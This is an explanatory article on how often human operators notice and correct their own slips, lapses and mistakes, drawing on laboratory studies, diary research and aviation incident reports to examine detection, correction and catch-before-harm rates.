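# How often human operators detect and correct their own errors before harm

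## Slips, lapses, mistakes and the steps from noticing an error to undoing it

Human error research studies how people go wrong in what they set out to do, such as when a nurse gives a dose late or an engineer deletes the wrong file. The field lies between psychology and engineering, and for a long time it focused mainly on finding the causes of errors and preventing them. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes a later shift of interest towards what happens after an error. People will err whatever the precautions, and they often notice and repair their own errors without help. How often they do this, and whether they do it in time, matters to anyone who designs a cockpit, a drug chart or a computer terminal. It also matters for software agents, programs that carry out computer work with little supervision, because they can issue the same destructive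 commands as people, which makes human performance an obvious standard of comparison.

In *A systems perspective of managing error recovery and tactical re-planning*, Kontogiannis (2011) criticized researchers for dealing almost exclusively with how people detect errors. Blavier and colleagues also found that recovery was the less developed topic. Figures for detected errors are therefore likely to be easier to find than figures for corrected ones.

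Any figure for how often operators catch their own errors depends on what counts as an error. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, argues that no action is an error in itself. An operator who opens a valve has erred only if the valve should have stayed shut at that moment, so judging the action requires a standard. The psychologist James Reason's well-known 1990 definition describes error as a planned course of thought or action that misses its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. Massaiu objects that this leaves open whose intention counts. If only the actor's own view counts, an act becomes a mistake only when the actor feels it was one. Errors the person never noticed would then drop out of the count, and everybody would catch 100% of their errors by definition. To measure self-detection, the standard has to come from outside the person, for instance from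 the instructions or from an expert who reviews the record.

### Error types and levels of performance

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) sorts errors by what the person intended. In slips and lapses, the actions do not go as planned. A slip is carrying out a right intention wrongly, and a lapse is forgetting or leaving out an intended step. In a mistake, the actions go exactly as planned but miss the goal because the plan was wrong.

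An engineer has to delete an old test database. She has two windows open, one for a test server and one for the live server that customers use. She plans to back up the data and then type the delete command in the test window. If she accidentally types it in the live window, that is a slip. If she picks the right window but forgets the backup, that is a lapse. If she wrongly believes the live server is unused and deliberately deletes its database, that is a mistake, and nothing seems wrong to her because she typed every command as she intended.

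Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are strong habit intrusions, in which a familiar routine takes over while attention is elsewhere. An engineer who always does her test work in the left-hand window will type there again on the day when it shows the live server. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. His error was psychologically as ordinary as typing in the wrong window. Reason insists that circumstances largely determine how much harm an error does. Classifying an error as a slip, lapse or mistake therefore doesn't indicate its severity. If the engineer's left-hand window had shown another test server, the same slip might have wasted only a minute.

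The other half of the standard vocabulary comes from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), in which Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels of performance by the kind of control a person uses. Skill-based performance is practised routine, such as typing, done without conscious attention. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. In knowledge-based performance, no stored rule fits, so the person has to set an explicit goal and reason about how the system works.

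Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, while mistakes can arise at either of the higher levels. The engineer's false belief about the live server could have arisen at either one. Perhaps she follows a rule that a server is safe to retire if nobody has logged in for a month. The rule works for test machines but fails for a machine that serves customers all day without anyone logging in. Reason calls this misapplying a normally good rule, and his medical example is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis. A rule can also be bad from the start. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician who rewired a signal box habitually bent old wires back when he should have removed them.

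Or the engineer may have no rule to follow. If she inherits a network without documentation, tries to work out from traffic figures which machines matter, and gets it wrong, she has made a knowledge-based mistake. Even trained people find it hard to switch from following rules to this kind of reasoning. Rasmussen cites the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. They told Congress that they were still trying to work out which procedure to use in a situation for which nobody had written one.

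These levels overlap. Rasmussen says that the boundary between skill and rule is not distinct and depends on training and attention. A new engineer who copies each step from a checklist is working by rule, but after some years she does the steps automatically, by skill. His rough test is that people can report the rules they follow but cannot describe how they control a skill. Two researchers could easily classify the same error under different levels, so a detection rate for one level alone may depend on who classified the errors. The meaning of "error" also varies. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* at one point uses the word only for slips and lapses and treats mistakes separately. A detection rate for "errors" in that narrow sense would leave out mistakes, and would probably be higher as a result.

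### Omissions, and rules broken on purpose

Reliability engineers often set psychology aside and classify errors by what an observer would see. An omission is an action left undone, and a commission is a wrong action. Massaiu points out that these categories overlap, since someone who does the wrong thing has usually also failed to do the right one. They also cut across the types above. The missing backup is an omission whatever caused it. The engineer may have forgotten it, which is a lapse, or believed that a nightly job had already copied the data, which is a mistake. A phone call may also have interrupted her, so that she returned to the screen thinking she was one step further along than she was. Reason concludes that omissions are the most frequent type of error because a step can be lost while a person forms the plan, holds it in memory, carries it out or checks progress.

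If she knows the backup rule but skips the backup because it takes forty minutes, she commits a violation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of accidents in South Korea, takes this distinction from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which classes slips, lapses and mistakes as unintentional and violations as deliberate. She has nothing to detect, because she already knew she was breaking the rule. Including violations would mean counting deliberate choices as detected errors, so both the number of detected errors and the total number of errors should exclude them.

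In practice, violations and errors are not always distinct. Massaiu observes that researchers also use "violation" for cases in which the person did not know the rule or misunderstood it. An engineer who skips a backup because she has never heard of the rule requiring one has an error to discover, so her act should be classed as a mistake when measuring detection. A violation can also occur alongside an ordinary error. If she skips the backup on purpose and then accidentally types in the wrong window, the slip still counts as an error.

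### From mismatch to recovery

*HCI in Italy* (Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues, 1996), a paper on designing software around its users, divides error handling into four phases: a mismatch emerges, then the person detects an error, identifies its source, and overcomes the mismatch.

Suppose the engineer has just typed the delete command in the live window. The command runs far longer than a small test database should need, so she notices a mismatch with what she expected. If she attributes it to a slow network, the process stops there. She detects the error when she realises that something she did caused the mismatch. Blavier and colleagues give the usual definition, from Zapf and Reason, under which a person detects an error by realising that it has occurred, whether or not they know its nature or cause. She identifies the error when she reads the server's name at the top of the window. She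 then recovers from it by stopping the command and restoring what it has already removed.

Rizzo and colleagues say that the phases often do not all occur, and that finding the source of an error can be irrelevant to correcting it. The engineer could restore the whole server to its state of an hour ago and carry on without knowing which of her commands did the damage. Jambon (1998), who writes about recovery procedures in user interfaces, takes the opposite view and treats it as self-evident that recovery is ineffective if the user can neither detect nor understand the error.

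Whether an operator must diagnose an error before undoing it depends on the kind of undo. She can restore a whole server without knowing what went wrong, but to restore one table and keep the rest of the hour's work, she has to know which table to restore. It is harder to undo an error without detecting it. She could do so by luck if she restored the server for an unrelated reason, but that should not count as catching the error.

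Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee recovery. Blavier and colleagues, following the psychologist Abigail Sellen, write that people who have found an error either try to remove its consequences or contain them, especially when the consequences are irreversible. The engineer can restore the database if she has a backup. Otherwise, she can take the site offline and warn the customers, which limits the loss but doesn't recover the data.

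The share of errors that people catch depends on when an error is said to start. In fast reaction tasks, the muscle for the wrong response sometimes tenses before the person gives the correct response, but too weakly to produce a visible error. Blavier and colleagues report that participants made ten times as many of these "error sketches" as actual errors, and corrected every one. If sketches count as errors, somebody who makes 100 actual errors and notices none has still corrected 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%. It makes more sense to start from something an observer could in principle see, such as the first key pressed in the wrong window.

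### The three rates and their denominator

Three rates describe how well people catch their own errors, and each divides by the number of errors made.

- The **self-detection rate** is the share of all errors made that the person who made them notices.
- The **correction rate** is the share of all errors made that the same person both notices and puts right.
- The **catch rate before harm** is the share of all errors made that the same person notices and puts right before damage is done.

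Containing an error without undoing it does not count as correcting it. A colleague's intervention does not count either, because all three rates cover only the person who made the error.

Suppose a team of database engineers makes 100 errors in a year, and an auditor with complete records finds them all. The figure is invented.

| Type of error | Errors made | Person notices | Person puts right | Person puts right before harm |
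|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 60 | 57 | 45 | 22 |
| Lapses | 15 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Mistakes | 25 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 60 | 25 |

The self-detection rate is 80%, the correction rate 60% and the catch rate before harm 25%. A manager who reported only the self-detection rate would be accurate but would leave out the 20 errors that the engineers noticed but could not repair, perhaps because they had no backup, and the 35 they repaired only after customers had lost service or orders.

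The other 75 errors did not necessarily all do harm. Reason holds that the vast majority of errors are inconsequential, and Massaiu cites an estimate by the safety researcher René Amalberti that one human error in 1,000 has unacceptably severe consequences. Some of the 20 errors that the engineers never noticed may have affected databases that nobody needed. A low accident rate is therefore poor evidence that people catch their errors, because many errors may be harmless even when nobody catches them.

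Other rates look similar to the correction rate but measure different things. The engineers corrected 60 of the 80 errors they noticed, or 75%, which is higher than their correction rate of 60% because it leaves out the errors they missed. Blavier and colleagues cite a rate of this kind, a recovery rate of up to 90% for errors that people detect themselves. Reliability engineers use the human error probability, which Massaiu gives as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If the team issued 10,000 commands in the year, with one opportunity for error in each, its human error probability is 1%. This probability measures how often people make errors, whether or not they notice them.

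A team's overall rates also depend on its mix of errors. Mistakes are the hardest type to catch in the table. This is consistent with work by Woods in 1984, which Blavier and colleagues cite, where operators easily detected their own execution errors but needed an outsider to spot errors of diagnosis. A hypothetical second team with the same rates for each type, but with 20 slips, 15 lapses and 65 mistakes, would detect about 61% of its own errors and catch about 12% before harm, even though its members are as alert as the first team's.

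The total number of errors, 100 in the invented team, is the hardest figure to obtain. Reason notes that many errors pass unnoticed by the person who makes them and by everyone nearby. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) draws on diary records of nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes, and is a rich source on how people realise they have erred. But people can only record errors that somebody noticed, so diaries cannot show how many errors occurred in total. In the invented team, suppose that colleagues spot 8 of the 20 errors the engineers missed, and only the auditor finds the other 12. Without the auditor, the team would know of 88 errors and would calculate its self-detection rate as 80 out of 88, or 91%, instead of 80%. Laboratory tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the right answers in advance and can count the errors that participants never noticed.

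## Self-detection rates for slips and mistakes in laboratory tasks

Two laboratory studies from the 1980s provide much of the evidence on how often people notice their own errors. Participants solved statistics problems in one and searched a computer database in the other. In both, they thought aloud as they worked, which let the researchers tell which errors they had noticed.

### Errors in statistics problems

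Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, asked 16 people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They noticed 69% of their errors. Alexander's master's thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998), breaks these errors down by type. Execution errors, such as getting a multiplication wrong, made up 62% of the total, and Alexander equates them with slips. Solution-method errors, such as using a formula that does not suit the data, made up another 21%, and she treats them as rule-based mistakes. Participants noticed 87% of their execution errors but only 52% of their solution-method errors.

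The remaining errors were skipped steps (9%), higher-level mathematical errors (5%), which Alexander equates with knowledge-based mistakes, and a few that fit no category (2%). She gives no detection rates for these, but the totals show that participants can have noticed very few of them. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), which reviews Allwood's study as a possible model for classifying spreadsheet errors, puts the total at 327. Applying Alexander's percentages to that total gives approximate counts:

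| Kind of error | Errors made | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 203 | 176 | 27 |
| Solution method | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| All others | 55 | 14 | 41 |
| Total | 327 | 226 | 101 |

The row for all other errors is the total minus the first two rows. Participants noticed about 14 of these 55 errors, or a quarter. About 29 of the 55 were skipped steps, so if participants had noticed even half of their skips, they would have noticed none of the other 26 errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* reports that they noticed no skips and a quarter of the higher-level errors. Skips, which produce nothing that could look wrong, therefore made up 9% of all the errors but 29% of those that remained at the end.

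The same paper gives lower rates than Alexander for the two main kinds of error, 83% for execution and 48% for solution method. The two summaries cannot both be right, and the overall rate of 69% fits Alexander's better. At 83% and 48%, participants would have noticed at most 65% of all their errors, even if they had noticed every error that fits no category. Alexander's rates allow up to 68%, and rounding could explain the remaining percentage point. The overall rate also has some independent support. If 29 skips were 29% of the surviving errors, about 100 of the 327 errors survived, or 31%, which is consistent with participants noticing 69%.

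The detection rate for skill-based errors also depends on how researchers classify skipped steps. A skipped step is a lapse if the student forgot it, but a mistake if she didn't know the problem required it. Counting every skipped step as a lapse would lower the rate from 87% to 76%.

Allwood described three kinds of behaviour through which participants found their errors:

- In a **direct error hypothesis**, the person suddenly thinks that a particular step is wrong. While adding up a column, a student might realise that she wrote a 7 instead of a 1 two lines earlier.
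- In **error suspicion**, a result looks strange, but the person does not yet know whether there is an error or where it is. An average higher than every number in the data would have this effect.
- In a **standard check**, the person goes over the work as a matter of routine, although nothing looks wrong.

Direct hypotheses, in which participants suddenly recognized an error, led them to 64% of their execution errors but only 23% of their solution-method errors. Suspicion about a strange result led them to 22% and 26%, and standard checks to 2% and 5%. (These shares add up to slightly more than the overall detection rates of 87% and 52%, probably because of rounding.) Participants were about as likely to notice a strange result after choosing a wrong method as after a slip in arithmetic, so the whole gap between the two kinds of error came from direct hypotheses. This makes sense, because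 no single step stands out as wrong when a person correctly applies the wrong formula.

Participants found so few errors through standard checks that they must have checked either rarely or badly. An earlier experiment suggests that more checking would have helped. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, also used two statistics problems, which ten people solved while thinking aloud. The participants noticed 25 of their 56 errors (45%). When instructed to check each substep after finishing it, they eliminated nine more, for a total of 34 (61%). Checking evidently helps people find errors they would otherwise miss, but 22 errors remained even after the instructed checks.

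The gap between 45% and 69% is odd for such similar tasks. The researchers may have counted errors differently. Allwood and Montgomery's ten participants averaged fewer than six errors each, while the 16 in the later study averaged about 20. The later problems may have been longer or harder, but the later count may also have included more small errors that are easy to detect, such as a wrong digit that the person fixes a second later.

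The kinds of error participants noticed fit this explanation. In the 1982 experiment, about half of the noticed errors were computational, and participants most often found their errors because a calculation gave an extreme value. In the 1984 study, nearly four in five were execution errors, most of which participants spotted directly. If a finer count explains the difference, the two groups may have been about equally good at catching the errors that would have spoiled their answers.

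### Errors in a database task

Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola (1987) looked for Allwood's three behaviours in a task closer to ordinary computer work. They asked 16 people to think aloud while finding and combining items in a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them, or 86%.

The experiment had two conditions, each with four sessions. In condition I, the complexity of the task varied between sessions. In condition II, participants looked for a different item each time, but the same record always contained it. Alexander gives the share of errors that went unnoticed in each:

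| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition I | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Condition II | 5% | 6% | 32% |

The figure of 5% for unnoticed slips and lapses in condition II is doubtful. Alexander's table divides each type of error into those found by each of the three behaviours and those that nobody noticed. These four parts should total about 100%, but in this column they total only 96%. If the mistake is in the unnoticed part, the correct figure is about 9%. If it is in another part, the 5% may be right. Her thesis summarises an earlier paper and is sometimes unreliable on details. For example, it defines sudden detection as a direct error hypothesis but later equates it with the standard check. The original paper should therefore take precedence over her table.

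Neither figure changes the main result for condition II, where participants missed far more of their knowledge-based mistakes than of their slips. In condition I, where the task was different, participants missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of their knowledge-based mistakes. The common claim that slips are easy to notice and mistakes hard therefore fits condition II much better than condition I.

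Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola attributed the missed slips to people often framing an intention in much more general terms than the actions that carry it out. Someone working out how to list every customer who ordered twice is thinking about customers and orders while typing field names and symbols. The planning takes up attention, so she is more likely to type something wrong and has less attention left to notice it. Condition I probably needed more planning because its tasks varied in complexity, which would explain why its participants missed roughly two to three times as many of their slips.

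The reason participants missed more knowledge-based mistakes in condition II is less clear. They detected 57% of these mistakes in condition I by becoming suspicious of a strange result, but only 37% in condition II. They detected 10% and 2%, respectively, through standard checks. Perhaps a wrong idea about the database produced fewer strange results when the task was a simple search. Participants may also have relaxed once they knew the record well.

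Participants noticed a larger share of their errors as they practised. The researchers attributed this to participants' growing ability to use feedback and to specify what they intended. But practice could also have raised the overall rate by changing the mix of errors. In condition I, the researchers expected repeated operations to become automatic, so that later sessions would bring fewer knowledge-based mistakes and more slips. When slips are easier to notice, this shift raises the overall rate even if people become no better at spotting either kind of error. At the detection rates from condition II, a person whose errors were half slips and half knowledge-based mistakes would notice about 82% of them. If slips rose to four-fifths of the errors, the person would notice about 90%.

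Bell et al. (1997), in *Individual-Differences in Undetected Errors in Skilled Cognitive Performance*, studied a task in which people apply rules to a string of digits until one digit remains. They write that skilled performers make fewer errors than novices but do not notice some of the errors they still make. These unnoticed errors occur in situations that differ slightly from the ones the person has practised.

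### The averages credited to Reason

Many readers will see these rates only as averages for Rasmussen's three levels. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports that people notice 86% of their skill-based errors, 73% of their rule-based errors and 70% of their knowledge-based errors. It reports that they both notice and correct about 70%, 50% and 25%, respectively. The table compares both sets of figures with the results of the two studies.

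| Level | Allwood, noticed | Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola, condition I, noticed | Condition II, noticed | SKYbrary, average noticed (range) | SKYbrary, noticed and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 87% | 84% | 91–95% | 86% (75–95%) | about 70% |
| Rule-based | 52% | 86% | 94% | 73% (50–90%) | about 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 25% | 82% | 68% | 70% (50–80%) | about 25% |

Writers usually credit the averages to James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, which has a chapter called *The detection of errors*. SKYbrary lists the book as further reading but gives no source for any of its figures. The two laboratory studies are obvious candidates for the underlying data, and some of the numbers fit. The top of the skill-based range, 95%, matches the rate in condition II. The bottom, 75%, is close to Allwood's rate if skipped steps count as lapses, and the bottom of the rule-based range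 is close to his 52%.

The knowledge-based figures are inconsistent. Allwood's 25% is far below the range of 50% to 80%, and a simple average of the three laboratory results is about 58%, not 70%. Whoever calculated the averages must have used at least one other study, left out some of Allwood's errors, or sorted them differently.

They also conflict with Reason's own description of these errors. *Human Error* (2005), a reader's notes on the book, reproduces a table in which Reason calls the detection of skill-based errors "usually fairly rapid and effective", but detection at the other two levels difficult and "often only achieved through external intervention". If people notice 70% or more of these errors by themselves, they need outside help with fewer than a third. Perhaps Reason had control rooms and other complex workplaces in mind, where a wrong diagnosis can persist for hours. A laboratory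 problem is much shorter, and people see the results soon enough to suspect a mistake.

SKYbrary's figures for errors noticed and corrected are closer to Reason's description. They cannot be traced to any study, but they closely resemble Allwood's rates for errors noticed. If skipped steps count as lapses, his participants noticed between 72% and 76% of their skill-based errors, depending on which summary is right. They noticed about half of their solution-method errors and a quarter of their higher-level errors. Rounding could easily turn those rates into SKYbrary's 70%, 50% and 25%.

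The resemblance may be a coincidence, but at least one writer has already described Allwood's detection rates as correction rates. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) cites his study for the claim that people detected and corrected logical errors in mathematics only about half the time. If SKYbrary's second set of figures came about in the same way, it repeats the detection rates of one study of 16 people and adds no separate evidence about correction.

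The two sets of figures can be compared only if they cover the same errors, and SKYbrary gives no indication that they do. If they do, people correct 81% of the skill-based errors they notice, but only 36% of the knowledge-based errors they notice. That difference is plausible, since a bad plan may be harder to repair than a typing error.

SKYbrary also divides errors by level: 61% are skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based. Allwood's shares for the corresponding kinds of error were 62%, 21% and 5%, with skips and uncategorised errors making up most of the rest. Weighting SKYbrary's average rates by its own shares gives overall rates of about 81% for self-detection and 60% for correction. The bottom and top of each self-detection range give overall rates of about 65% and 92%. People at the bottom would miss more than four times as many of their errors as those at the top, a difference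 that matters to designers and that the 81% average doesn't show.

The division counts errors and is a poor measure of how risky each kind of work is. According to SKYbrary, people carry out far more skill-based tasks than knowledge-based ones, so any single knowledge-based task is more likely to go wrong than a skill-based one. If an engineer spends a day on an unfamiliar system, knowledge-based mistakes will probably make up more than 11% of the engineer's errors.

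### How far the rates carry beyond the laboratory

The laboratory rates for the rarer types of error are based on very few cases. Allwood's 25% for higher-level errors means participants noticed about 4 of 16. If the errors were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 52%. The true uncertainty is probably greater because errors by the same person are not independent, and a single participant who badly misunderstood the statistics could have made several of the 16.

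People noticed 45% of their errors in one set of statistics problems, 69% in another and 86% in the database task. A larger sample would not have removed these differences. An average of the three rates would not describe any of these tasks, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to describe a fourth.

Even for the simplest slips, the detection rate depends on how visible the result is. *Spreadsheet Errors* cites findings by the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko that people proofreading a text detect and correct nearly 90% of misspellings that do not form a word, but only about 70% of those that form another valid word. The text may have been somebody else's, but the same pattern should apply to people's own slips. An engineer who mistypes a server's name is more likely to notice if the result is nonsense than if it is the name of another server. An average rate for all skill-based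 errors would overstate her chance of noticing that she had named another server, a slip that could lead her to destroy the wrong data.

The self-detection rate also depends on what the experimenter counts as an error. Suppose a participant writes down a wrong number, uses it correctly in five more lines, and never notices. One experimenter might record one missed error, and another might record six because all six lines are wrong. Choosing a standard of correctness can be just as difficult. A wrong multiplication is clearly an error, but two statisticians may disagree about whether a method was acceptable. Rates for mistakes are therefore likely to depend more on the experimenter's judgement than rates for slips do.

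Thinking aloud could raise or lower the detection rates. People who have to describe each step may notice errors they would have missed in silence. But talking also takes attention away from the task, so they may make more slips and notice fewer of them. Both main studies used the method, as did Allwood and Montgomery, so comparing them cannot show how large the effect is.

Alexander doubted that results from earlier laboratory studies would apply to aviation, because most of the tasks were self-paced, fairly simple and made few competing demands on the participant. A student who is puzzled by an impossible average can stop and look for the cause, but a pilot on approach has to keep flying the aircraft, and an engineer repairing a failed server may be interrupted by people asking when it will be back. If this reasoning is correct, people detect a smaller share of their own errors in real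 work than in the laboratory.

Professionals may, however, detect more of their errors than laboratory participants do. Participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, so they had less reason to check it than a professional would. Many professionals also know their systems far better than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar database, which should make a strange result easier to recognise. To address this uncertainty, Zapf et al. (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, combined two laboratory experiments on word processing with a field study of computer users. Neither method is sufficient alone, since researchers can control the task in the laboratory but can only observe ordinary work in the field. Only measurements from hazardous work can show whether time pressure outweighs knowledge and motivation.

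The laboratory tasks were also harmless, so the studies measure self-detection rates, but we cannot calculate from them how often people catch errors before harm. A student who notices an impossible average can start again, and so can someone whose search brings up the wrong record. In condition I of the database study, participants found more than half of their knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked strange, so the command had already run. That is soon enough for a search. If the command had deleted records, they would have noticed just as many mistakes, but only after the records were gone.

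## How people notice their own errors, and which errors escape them

To notice an error, a person has to compare what happened with what should have happened. According to Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, this requires that people monitor their own behaviour and that there be a discrepancy for them to find. An engineer who means to work in the test window can catch her mistake when she sees the live server's name at the top of the screen, but she will miss it if she never looks at the name. If she instead chooses the live server because she wrongly believes it is unused, she can look at the name and still find no discrepancy, because everything on the screen is as she expects.

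People can also miss an error because they check the wrong thing. Norman describes a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the side mirror but said "window" instead. The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request several times without noticing the error. Norman thinks the driver was monitoring only whether the word came out properly, which it did. Nobody can directly compare a general intention, such as driving home, with a movement, such as lowering one hand on the steering wheel, so Norman supposes that people break an intention into finer and finer steps and monitor each level separately. Similarly, an engineer can proofread a delete command, find every letter correct, and still not notice that she typed it in the wrong window.

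### Four ways an error comes to light

Sellen distinguished three ways in which people notice errors themselves, and a fourth in which somebody else does it for them.

In **action-based detection**, people notice the error from the action itself, before they see its result. Typists often know they have hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, but put it on while thinking that this wasn't what they wanted to do. One person in Norman's collection of slips stopped just before pouring tea into an empty tomato can next to the cup. People often make such slips while thinking about something else, and notice them only when their attention returns to what they intended. An onlooker is of little help, because someone who sees a person making tea has no reason to think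 that the person wanted coffee.

In **outcome-based detection**, people notice an error because the result isn't what they expected. One of Norman's subjects poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and realised only when she went to pour coffee and saw the remains of the juice. According to Alexander, Sellen held that this kind of detection has four conditions. The person must expect a particular result, the actual result must be observable, the person must be paying enough attention to observe it, and they must connect the surprise with their own action. The juice was visible the whole time, so she probably wasn't paying enough attention to notice it. People can also check for errors they know they are prone to, such as writing last year's date in January.

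A **limiting function** is a constraint that reveals a wrong action by blocking it, as when a key won't turn because it belongs to another door. Alexander describes an airline first officer who tried to enter a restriction in the flight management system, the computer that handles the route. The system rejected the entry, and he tried again before discovering that he was using the wrong mode. A block makes it obvious that something is wrong but not what, so people may well repeat the error before they understand it.

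The last way is **detection by another person**, though the person who made the error may have to be persuaded. Someone telling a story about water skiing said that another "car" had almost hit the skier. A listener interrupted and corrected "car" to "boat", but the storyteller didn't believe the listener until a second one confirmed it.

### What people wrote in their diaries

Sellen asked 75 people to report all the errors they made during the day and how they detected them. *Detection of Everyday Errors* covers nearly 600 errors, about eight per person. The percentages below come from Alexander's summary of Sellen's 1990 account. The last column is calculated from those percentages and excludes lapses and errors that other people found.

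| How the error came to light | Share of all recorded errors | Share of slips and mistakes that people found themselves |
|---|---|---|
| From the action | 11.2% | 19% |
| From the outcome | 39.5% | 68% |
| Through a limiting function | 7.6% | 13% |
| Through another person | 15.6% | |
| Lapses, which Sellen set apart | 26.2% | |

When people found their own slips and mistakes, they noticed them from the outcome about two thirds of the time. Other people found about a fifth of all the slips and mistakes in the diaries.

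Diaries leave out errors that nobody noticed, so none of these percentages is a detection rate. They describe only how the recorded errors were noticed.

Diaries and collections of slips are probably skewed even as records of the errors people notice. Norman examined roughly 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection, and refused to give percentages because observers are selective in what they record. Eldridge, Sellen and Bekerian (1992), in *Memory Problems at Work*, warn that diaries are likely to contain too few failures that are hard to notice or easy to forget, and too many with serious consequences.

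Diaries seem to miss many slips. *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (2007) reports that 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips each in a week, or less than one a day. The number varied widely between people (standard deviation 4.9), and those under more stress did not report more slips. But someone who types for a living probably presses more than six wrong keys in a morning. People evidently don't write down slips that they fix within a second, which are the ones they are most likely to notice from the action itself.

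Sellen's 11.2% for detection from the action is therefore probably too low, and the two thirds for outcomes too high. If her participants wrote down only one in five of the errors they noticed from the action, but all of those they noticed in other ways, outcomes would account for about 38% of the slips and mistakes they found themselves, instead of 68%. Allwood's laboratory results also support this, since his participants found most of their execution errors through direct error hypotheses, which Alexander treats as a form of action-based detection.

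The two-thirds figure may still be a fair guide to errors that matter enough for people to remember, but it is a poor guide to errors overall.

### When the outcome is the harm

Noticing an error from its outcome is good enough when the outcome is juice in a mug, but it can't prevent harm when the harm is the first thing the person can observe. Norman mentions an experimental text editor with separate modes for writing and commands. If a user tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while in command mode, the editor destroyed the whole manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. The user would presumably have noticed at once but could not have recovered the manuscript.

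When the first visible outcome of an error is the harm, people can prevent it only by noticing the error from the action or by running into a block. Those two ways account for about a third of the slips and mistakes that Sellen's participants found themselves. If the same proportions held in such a task, and people noticed 80% of their errors, they would notice only about 26% of all their errors in time. This estimate is rough because the 80% is invented and the third is probably too low, for the reasons above. However, people notice some errors from the action only just after performing it, which is too late for a command that takes effect when the user presses Enter.

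Most actions, however, have more than one outcome, and harm is rarely the first. Alexander describes an airline captain whose aircraft was cleared to descend to 8,000 feet. He understood the clearance and meant to set 8,000 in the altitude window, but he entered 3,000. The first outcome of his slip was a wrong number in the window, which was harmless. Anyone who read the window before the aircraft reached 8,000 feet could have corrected the error by turning a knob. In another of her cases, a pilot who meant to preselect a frequency on the second radio channel changed the active channel instead. The crew noticed this outcome too, because the radio suddenly went quiet, long before the error could have endangered anyone.

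Whether outcome-based detection comes too late depends on what the person can see between the action and the damage. If a delete command first lists what it will remove and waits for confirmation, the list is an early outcome, and an engineer who expected three test tables will be surprised to see four hundred tables of customer orders. If the command runs silently, she may not discover the error until a customer calls.

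An early outcome only helps people who look at it with a definite expectation. The captain's 3,000 was on display, but the slip still ended up in a database of aviation incidents. The engineer may confirm the list without reading it because it has been correct every other day. She would then fail to meet Sellen's condition of paying enough attention, and printing the list would not have helped.

### Why mistakes escape

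Comparing an action with its intention can reveal a slip but not a mistake, because in a mistake the two match. Blavier and colleagues report Sellen's conclusion that people can detect slips through internal feedback, but can detect mistakes only through limiting functions or external feedback.

One captain in Alexander's incident reports was making his second landing after initial training on the aircraft. To avoid raising the nose too early, he waited for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet. He did not know that the system omits them if the aircraft descends too quickly. He followed his plan correctly, and the silence was consistent with his belief that he was still too high. Nothing contradicted that belief until the aircraft landed very hard.

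His case also shows a less obvious reason why mistakes are hard to detect. Outcome-based detection depends on people expecting the right result, but their expectations usually come from the same beliefs as their plan. An engineer who deletes a database because she thinks nobody uses it expects the command to finish and nothing else to happen, and at first that is what she sees. When a customer complains an hour later, she has to connect the complaint with a deletion she regards as successful. If she is sure the database was unused, she will probably look elsewhere for the cause first. Operators in control rooms can stay fixed on a wrong diagnosis in much the same way.

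People also sometimes have no clear expectation to compare with the result. Someone choosing how to reorganise a network may have only a vague idea of what a good result would look like, unlike someone adding up a column, who knows there is one right total. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods and remain "a matter of debate" even after someone detects them.

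The laboratory studies found that people notice many of their own mistakes. They can notice some before they act. Blavier and colleagues point out that an intention often comes back to mind between planning and acting, and that people may then realise it conflicts with something else they know. An engineer who plans on Monday to retire a server on Friday may remember on Wednesday that the accounts department runs the payroll from it. If she carried out the plan within seconds, she would have no such chance to catch the mistake.

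People can also notice their errors by checking against a standard that does not depend on their own beliefs. In the incident reports, Alexander could identify how flight crews noticed 37 of the mistakes they found without outside help. In 13 cases they noticed an outcome other than the behaviour of the aircraft, and in 12 they were doing a routine check, such as going through the settings of the flight management system at fixed points in the flight. Such a check can reveal a mistake if the crew compare the settings with the clearance they received, but not if they compare them with what they remember wanting to enter. The sample contains only mistakes that crews found and then reported, so it cannot show how many mistakes their checks missed.

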